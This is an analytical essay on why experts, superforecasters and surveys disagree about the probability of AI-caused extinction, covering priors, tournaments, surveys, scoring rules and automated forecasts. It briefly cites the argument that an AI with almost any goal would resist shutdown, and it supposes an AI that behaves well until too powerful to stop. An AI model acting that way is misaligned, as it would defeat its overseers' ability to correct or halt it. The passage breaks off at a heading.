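Suppose two people have the same evidence and agree on how strong it is. Each multiplies their prior odds by the same likelihood ratio:

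A's new odds / B's new odds = A's prior odds / B's prior odds

The evidence cancels out. Whatever ratio remains between their odds must have been there from the start.

For example, suppose Priya starts at 1% and Owen at 0.1%, and they find evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. Priya moves to about 9.2% and Owen to about 1%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 0.9 percentage points to more than 8. Failing to converge therefore does not prove that anyone is stubborn. Evidence that multiplied the odds by a million would bring them together by making both nearly certain, but nobody has evidence that strong about superintelligence.

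On this reading, experts and superforecasters would still differ by a factor of eight after sharing everything they knew, because they started about that far apart. Both groups barely moved, which would also make sense if they had already heard most of the arguments, or if the arguments on each side roughly cancelled out.

The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Facts about neural networks can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different general views of how fragile the world is. In addition, the most and least worried participants largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators. If they had disagreed about AI risk because they had different information about AI, their forecasts for the next few years should have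 differed too.

That last inference is weaker than it looks, because two people can both give a 60% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030 and still interpret a pass differently. One may think it makes disaster much more likely, while the other thinks it only shows that AI has become more useful.

The simplest explanation that doesn't involve priors about catastrophe is that the participants never really exchanged their arguments. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one participant says that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten what he had been thinking, and that his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubts that he has ever learned much from a written comment thread and wishes he could have set up calls. A third wonders whether strong team identities made both sides less willing to change their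 minds. The participants also had dozens of other questions to answer, so they probably gave many arguments about AI a quick look at best.

People may also have seen the same argument and judged its strength differently. For example, some argue that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off. One person may find this claim ten times as plausible in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. Another may reply that clever people can produce a persuasive argument for almost anything, so the existence of this one is weak evidence. They disagree about the likelihood ratio because they disagree about how far to trust abstract arguments when there is no track record to check them against. That trust is a kind of prior about arguments in general. It may rest partly on experience that is hard to convey in a discussion, such as years of watching confident predictions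 fail.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, suggests a less flattering explanation: participants may have stuck to their forecasts because they were looking for support for what they already believed, rather than carefully weighing the evidence. They may have felt freer to do this about distant dates because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, the article reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

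The overestimate suggests that these people were somewhat out of touch with everyone else's views. The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence. Hubinger thinks that current models carry little risk and superintelligence carries a lot, so he would give unremarkable forecasts for next year and alarming ones for later even if he weighed the evidence perfectly. A sceptic's estimate of one in a billion for 2100 is also just as hard to test as an estimate of 50%.

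### Putting 22 people on one question

The institute then tried to address the most obvious objection, that participants had too little time for AI. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the risk to work only on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a "concerned" group, made up of domain experts, and a "sceptical" group, made up mainly of superforecasters. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a method for finding out why they disagree. These participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

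The groups estimated the probability of extinction or an equally lasting collapse by 2100. A collapse counted if, for example, the population stayed below one million for a million years. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

These figures differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. If the two groups had fully shared their evidence and weighed it the same way, their prior odds would have had to differ by the same factor. That seems like a lot to attribute to different starting points, so I suspect they also judged the strength of the arguments differently. The gap is much harder to explain as a failure to listen to each other.

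The organisers also measured how much each crux mattered. Participants estimated the chance that a question would resolve as "yes" by 2030, and what their probability of AI catastrophe would be after a yes and after a no. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository, which holds the study's data and code, includes an invented participant, Eve. She puts catastrophe at 3% and thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate would still be 3% if the attack happened, so the question has no value as a crux for her.

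Suppose instead that Eve would raise her estimate to 10% after such an attack. Her estimate would then have to fall to about 1.8% if the deadline passed without one, because her estimate today must equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is (0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% ≈ 3%). People often say what would make them more worried, but forget that they should become slightly less worried if it doesn't happen.

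The participants estimated that one of the best questions they found would close about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Several questions together might close more of it, and people may be wrong about how they will react to events. But the participants had spent weeks searching for near-term evidence that would settle their argument, and by their own account had found very little.

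The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that AI will probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with both medians around 90%. Their estimates were also closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low human wellbeing and large falls in population. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, compared with 0.12% and 20% for the worst outcome this century. Much of the disagreement was about whether that outcome could come so soon, which depends on how fast AI goes from matching people to overpowering them and how well societies respond in the meantime.

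### What large surveys add

The tournament and the collaboration involved small groups. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed far more people, 2,778 AI researchers, but did not have them argue with each other. In its most quoted question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares reused that question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and report that 1,321 researchers had answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

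The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. People can therefore use the same data to say that AI researchers put the risk at 16%, the mean, or 5%, the median, depending on whether they want to sound alarming or calm. The question had no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 5% is not comparable with the 3% from the XPT experts.

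Wording made a clear difference. AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. If both figures measured settled beliefs, the narrower question could not have the higher median, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Mentioning loss of control probably made a particular disaster easier to picture, and many respondents seem to have worked out a number on the spot.

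The institute found a far bigger effect when it surveyed the public alongside the XPT. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 30 million when they answered with odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events for comparison. One of the institute's staff thinks experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the format because they had considered views or more practice with probabilities. He is probably right, but the public's two medians differ by a factor of 1.5 million, so even an effect a thousandth as large would change the experts' median by a factor of about 1,500.

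AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Second-hand accounts give quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%. If those are right, the median has doubled since 2023, at least on that wording. But a difference in wording also doubled the median within the 2023 survey, so before concluding that researchers have become more worried, it would be wise to check that AI Impacts asked similar people the same question in both surveys.

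Surveys like these show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few activists, and that most AI researchers do not expect it. They do not show why respondents gave their answers, so someone who says 5% could have reached that number the way Anna, Ben or Carl did.

### Does learning about the arguments raise people's estimates?

One way to separate evidence from priors is to ask what people have read. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people in machine learning and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He asked how well they knew AI safety ideas such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, including staying switched on. He also asked whether they agreed with statements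 such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. People who knew more of these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

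Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared is about 0.05). The sample also included perhaps eight or ten safety researchers who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. Most had come through the same fellowship that funded the survey. A few such respondents can produce much of a correlation this size.

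It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people more concerned or concern leads them to learn the arguments. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary than people who find it silly. To test whether the arguments change minds, a researcher would have to control who reads them.

In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and he could not show that the warnings had more effect than the news article. This was a weak test, though, because respondents read for only five minutes.

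Kestin and Soares tested whether about an hour of discussion would change people's estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for their probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the before and after answers for 89 of them.

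The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer at all, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The people who moved were mainly newcomers:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
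| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This could mean that the talk gave people evidence, which newcomers had not heard before and experts had, or that newcomers were easier to impress. They heard from one gifted advocate who had written a book on the subject, and there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have changed after an hour with a skeptic such as Yann LeCun. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's, which is slightly worrying after a single evening. The 20% of experts who moved down were only two people.

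The Harvard figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. The Harvard respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their answers were conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded.

The two studies' results also differ on familiarity. Field found that people who knew more were more worried. At Harvard, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the people who were more familiar were less worried. The results most likely differ because the studies attracted different people. People who know the arguments well and find them weak rarely answer surveys by safety researchers, but some of them might go to hear Soares to disagree with him.

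### How much a thousand answers are worth

It is natural to think that 1,321 researchers must be more reliable than 29. This depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Averaging many experts' estimates reduces the effect of their individual errors, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If the experts all overestimate a risk for the same reason, the average will be too high as well, and surveying more experts with the same bias won't correct it.

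The same idea can be put in a formula. Suppose each of *n* people gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of people. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the whole group:

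effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With *n* = 1,321 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,321 / 397, or about 3.3. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in estimates of AI catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. The effective sample size would be about 20 with ρ = 0.05 and about 93 with ρ = 0.01. For any fixed ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer.

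If forecasters' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the 29 experts in the XPT are equivalent to about 3.1 independent people and the 88 superforecasters to about 3.2. The size of a survey is then almost no help in deciding which group to believe. The formula applies to averages. Medians behave a little differently, but they can't remove a shared error either.

Researchers' errors are likely to be correlated because they learn from the same few books and essays, work with the same kind of model, and talk to one another. If a widely accepted assumption is wrong, such as one about how quickly AI will be able to improve itself, it will push many of their estimates in the same direction.

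Forecasters can disagree widely and still share a bias, just as thermometers can differ by ten degrees and still read two degrees too high on average. Superforecasters' estimates vary so much that their individual errors must be large, which lowers ρ, but most of them could still be making the same mistake, such as treating AI like earlier technologies that people overhyped.

An effective sample of about three is still better than one person. A reader who has been relying on whichever researcher they heard most recently would do well to use the median of the 1,321 estimates instead, without treating it as a measurement with a tiny margin of error.

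### Who chooses the field, and who answers

Shared errors can also come from how people enter a group. Someone who thinks AI might destroy humanity is more likely to become a safety researcher than someone who finds the idea absurd. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members regard extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement also point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and may not be typical of their professions.

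Selection can also push estimates down, since people who expect AI to kill everyone might well choose not to build it. Kestin and Soares note that people who choose a career in building AI may be inclined to believe its problems are solvable.

Non-response can also skew a survey's average. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, 200 are worried and would say 20%, and 800 are unworried and would say 1%. The true average is 4.8%. If 20% of the worried and 7.5% of the unworried reply, the 40 worried and 60 unworried respondents will average 8.6%, nearly double the true figure, even though the overall response rate is a normal-looking 10%. The median is 1% either way, which is one reason to prefer it here. But if fewer than 5% of the unworried replied, the worried would be in the majority and the median would jump to 20%.

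Field's survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and he acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. With a majority that large, some concern must be fairly common, but the true share who agree could be a good deal lower.

The experts' estimates still deserve consideration, even if worry about AI drew some of them to the field. People who fear epidemics are probably more likely to become epidemiologists, but most of us still want to hear from epidemiologists when a new virus appears. How someone came to study a subject doesn't settle whether they are right about it, and years of study may have taught them things that outsiders don't know. An expert who entered the field out of worry and became less worried, or entered it for the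 mathematics and became alarmed, is especially informative, because selection can't explain the change.

The adversarial collaboration offers some evidence that knowledge alone does not explain the gap. Its sceptics spent weeks with the arguments and with people who believed them, and still put the risk at 0.12%, so their low estimates were not due to unfamiliarity with the vocabulary. The concerned experts put it at 20% after hearing the best objections that a group of excellent forecasters could offer.

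Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions about the next year or two, where the safest guess is often that little will change. A habit of guessing that way could mislead them badly about a technology with no precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-range accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so their record doesn't yet help to settle whether the habit is misleading them about AI.

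Not all good forecasters give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe of any kind happens before the arrival of highly capable AI that can plan strategically. The XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. These events differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but that probably doesn't fully explain a twelvefold gap. Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer, or members who already worried about it may have been more eager to make the forecast.

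## Whether a record of past forecasts can support the estimate

Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters both earned their reputations by forecasting other things accurately, yet they give very different figures for catastrophic AI risk. Still, a good record is the usual reason to believe a number that comes without an explanation. Few people know how a weather service arrives at a 70% chance of rain, but they take an umbrella because it has rained on about seven in ten of the days with that forecast.

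In their essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who wants a sceptic to believe an unexplained probability of AI extinction has to appeal to past successes. An insurer can point to similar past cases, and an astronomer can use counts of small asteroid impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor see neither similar cases nor a trusted theory for AI extinction. They don't think appealing to past successes works either, for reasons that depend on how people grade forecasts.

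### How to grade a probability

Calibration is the simplest test, but a forecaster can pass it without knowing much. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. Someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but is no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A far more useful forecaster, who is just as well calibrated, says 90% on 50 of the days, when it rains 45 times, and 10% on the other 150, when it rains 15 times.

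A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome, and it can distinguish between these two people. One such rule, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over the 200 days, the person who always says 30% averages 0.21, and the better forecaster averages 0.09.

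The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

Both rules are *proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

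The rules differ most on rare events:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | −13.8 | almost 0 |

If the event happens, the two forecasts get almost equally bad Brier scores, but the logarithmic penalty is three times as large for the lower one. A forecast of exactly zero, such as Huang's 0% taken literally, would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity if the event happened, and no later success could make up for it.

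Narayanan and Kapoor think this harsh treatment of low forecasts encourages people who are unsure to report the top of their range. That is a little overstated because a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 2.5%. The average is 1%, so she should report that and bet on it, even though she thinks one in a million is the likelier value.

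### From elections to extinction

Good forecasting records exist, mostly in politics and economics. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters were as good at telling what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. But a forecast for 2100 is for a date about ninety times further away than 300 days. Evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce because researchers don't want to wait decades for results, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions only one study of forecasts over 25 years.

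The subject of a forecast matters as well as its distance. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at reading polls has nothing to do with aliens. Extinction from AI is a little closer to ordinary forecasting, since it depends partly on how companies and governments behave, which superforecasters study. But it also depends on whether people can control a machine more capable than they are, and nobody has a record of forecasting that.

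Even waiting for the deadline would provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose humanity is still here in September 2036, ten years after Hubinger gave his figure. Someone who had put the risk at 10% gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and someone who had put it at 1% gave it 99%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster is 99/90, or 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's opinion of either. If humanity were not here, nobody could record the result. The lowest forecast will therefore get the best score whenever anyone is able to score them, so a better score for the optimists in 2036 would be weak evidence that they had been right to be so confident.

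### F and G

In an argument about rare events in general, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them exactly, while G does the same except that it never reports less than 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, G still says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

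According to Narayanan and Kapoor, F, the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks from a forecaster's record.

Their derivation is short. F and G give different answers on only 1% of the questions. On those questions F's expected advantage is on the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score, so over all questions it is on the order of ε² and ε³. Meanwhile each forecaster's score varies a great deal by luck, with a variance of roughly 0.1 per question. For the advantage to stand out from the luck, the number of questions has to be around 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With ε at 0.01, those are 10⁸ and 10¹². (They leave out the constants. Including them would raise the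 first figure to about two billion.)

But F and G are forecasting *different* events in this thought experiment, and nearly all the luck comes from that. F might do badly because her questions had surprising answers. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where they agree, however surprising the answers were.

A rough calculation, which is not in their essay, shows how much this matters. Take a question with a true probability *p* below ε. On average, F's logarithmic score beats G's by

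p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

If *p* is 0.5%, for example, F loses to G by 0.69 when the event happens and beats G by 0.005 when it doesn't, for an average gain of about 0.0015. Averaging over every *p* from 0 to ε gives a gain of about ε/4 per question. Its variance is also about ε/4, nearly all of it from the few occasions when the event happens.

After *N* such questions, F's expected lead is *N*ε/4 and its standard deviation is √(*N*ε/4). On a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when her expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

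Nε/4 = 1.645 × √(Nε/4), which gives N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 11/ε

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,100 questions. If the true probabilities run from 0 to 1, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume, only a fraction ε of the questions separate F from G, so the total rises to about 11/ε², or roughly 100,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 8/ε and 8/ε² questions.

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
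|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same events, true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

Only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. F would lose about 2.75 points on those and gain about 5.5 on the rest, leaving her ahead by 2.75, as the formula predicts. But with so few events happening, the bell curve is only an approximation. Calculating from the exact number of events, with a Poisson distribution, gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 questions, and she needs about 1,400 to reach 95%. Comparing F and G question by question still reduces the number of questions needed from a hundred million to a hundred thousand, and choosing only rare events still reduces it to something over a thousand.

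Larger errors are even easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million on each of the same 300 unrelated questions. If the first is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen, an outcome the second gave a 0.03% chance. If the second is right, almost certainly none of them will happen, an outcome the first gave a 5% chance. The test is about equally good at detecting someone who exaggerates rare risks and someone who dismisses them.

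So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the error is undetectable, though they are right that the records forecasters have today can't reveal it. Tournaments ask a few dozen or a few hundred questions, and most of the events are not rare. Unlike F and G, two real forecasters also disagree about ordinary questions, and those disagreements would obscure any difference in their forecasts of very unlikely events. A useful test would need hundreds of separate rare events with early deadlines, such as whether a particular bank will fail this month. Distinguishing a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 of them.

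A forecaster who knows exactly how often banks fail could still be badly wrong about AI. Such a forecaster has shown care with small probabilities, which is some reason to trust them, but hasn't shown any knowledge of superintelligence. The lack of similar past events seems a much stronger objection to relying on records than the number of forecasts needed to test small probabilities.

### The XPT's first results

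In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute graded forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had been resolved, which covered subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields performed about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

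Individual participants did not beat either a simple rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This supports the worry that superforecasters' records partly reflect a habit of expecting little change.

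AI was where the participants were most surprised. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to results that AI systems then achieved:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

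The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results clearly aren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models led to all of them. Treating them as a single result gives a ratio of perhaps between two and four. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

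Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about their own subject as much as better information.

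In the XPT, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range risk estimates, so it did not show whose estimates to trust. The institute compared accuracy with estimates of several different risks by 2100 and found no statistically significant correlations.

This may mean that short-range forecasting skill has no bearing on long-run risk estimates, or only that 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.2, but scores on the 38 questions are noisy enough to halve the observed correlation. The institute would then see about 0.1, and with 169 people it would need about 0.15 for significance. The result does rule out a relationship strong enough for a reader to use now to pick a side. Another batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial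 general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating danger?

If superforecasters were too slow to expect better AI, that is some reason to think they were also too slow to expect catastrophe. The dangers that worry Hubinger and Hinton come from AI that is more capable than people, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for it.

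*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Someone who accepts both numbers but sees only a 10% chance of those capabilities would put the overall yearly risk at 0.42%. If the models do reach those capabilities, the figure should be 1.5%, so her mistake about AI progress will have made her estimate of the danger less than a third of what it should be.

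The superforecasters' own answers suggest a limit to this correction for extinction. Even when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk was only a sixth of the experts'. A superforecaster could therefore correct a completely wrong forecast of when such AI would arrive and still be much less worried than the experts. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how AI will behave and how people will respond, which none of the resolved questions tested.

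Benchmarks can also mislead people about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance. They agree with the forecast because the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams, but they don't think passing those exams shows even whether AI will replace workers. They accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones. When they reissued their essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they noted that Narayanan advises the institute's continuing panel of AI experts.

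Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the best forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One explanation he reports is that forecasters made a single large mistake, about progress from 2022 to 2026, and will do better once it has passed. Another is that starting from historical rates, usually the best method, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models with more computing power and data.

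If the second explanation is right, superforecasters should listen more respectfully than they usually do to people who reason from first principles about superintelligence. That wouldn't show that these people's p(doom) is accurate. Unlike scaling laws, which researchers fitted to many measurements, the arguments about extinction have no fitted curve to support them. A method's success with one big idea is also limited evidence that it will succeed with the next.

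### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, helps only if studying the question is the best way to predict other people's answers. Researchers have tested the method on questions with checkable answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it did as well as ordinary scoring.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the defence of reciprocal scoring assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both assumptions look doubtful for forecasts of AI extinction. More effort may not help where there is little evidence to find, and participants in any repeat of the XPT could easily use its published results to guess each other's answers.

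Agreement under reciprocal scoring is weak evidence of accuracy, especially once the participants know one another's views. Suppose a forecaster in a second tournament spends a month on the question and comes to believe that the risk is 5%. If she expects the other superforecasters to stay near their published median of 0.38%, she will earn most by answering close to 0.38% herself. If they all reason this way, the new median will be close to the old one whatever they believe. Someone who privately thinks the risk is one in a billion has the same reason to raise his answer, and in a group whose members all say 10%, the incentive would be to answer near 10%.

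The first XPT had no earlier medians to copy, so its results suffer less from this problem. There is also some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well make better short-range forecasts, though nobody knows whether they also make better long-range ones. The lower risk estimates that such people gave in the XPT should probably count only slightly in favour of low figures, because the superforecasters did best at predicting one another's forecasts.

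### Forecasting smaller harms

Another approach is to forecast AI harms that are small enough for people to survive and observe. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which Harford described under a slightly different name. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models forecast a range of disasters, and the project reports their median forecast. The thresholds for smaller harms combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so an event might qualify by killing 100,000 people or causing $220 billion in economic damage.

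AIRO also forecasts a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The experts' figures below come from a similar question that the institute put to its panel in May and June:

| Deadline | AIRO, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | Expert panel, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% |

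Harford gave the AI figure for 2050 as below 5%, not 6%. The models make new forecasts every week, so the estimate may have fallen between the launch and his column. The individual models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The case for taking these figures seriously again rests on a record. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short rationale. Models can also answer far more questions than people can, so their forecasts might eventually cover the hundreds of rare events that a proper test needs. But 52 weekly forecasts of the same cyberattack would still be one test, because they share an outcome.

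Even models that match superforecasters on ordinary questions have the same gap in their record. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that the models are now hard for skilled people to beat, but that they sometimes misuse probability or trust their own reasoning too much. Alexander adds that about a year ago, models did markedly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens. AIRO relies on such questions. When each model assumed unusually fast AI progress over the next six months, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. It is hard to know how well the models had thought through the assumption.

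The four models' estimates aren't independent of one another either. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, which learned from much of the same writing, presumably including many published estimates of AI risk. The models may agree with a human median partly because they are repeating human estimates they learned from.

The hardest step is going from forecasts of smaller harms to forecasts of extinction. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody knows how AI accidents that kill a thousand people relate to ones that kill everyone. Small disasters might be a sign of worse ones to come, or they might frighten governments into preventing them. An AI that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop might cause no small disasters at all. A forecaster with an excellent record on AIRO's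 smaller harms would therefore deserve a lot of trust about the next cyberattack, but only a little more than other informed people about extinction.

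## How uncertainty grows along a many-step argument

A good forecasting record gives little reason to trust someone's probability of extinction, so readers have to look at the argument behind it. Most people who state a p(doom) never write that argument out. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, set his out in six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each step a probability. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. This includes extinction and, in his view, permanently losing control to machines.

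### Six steps to 5%

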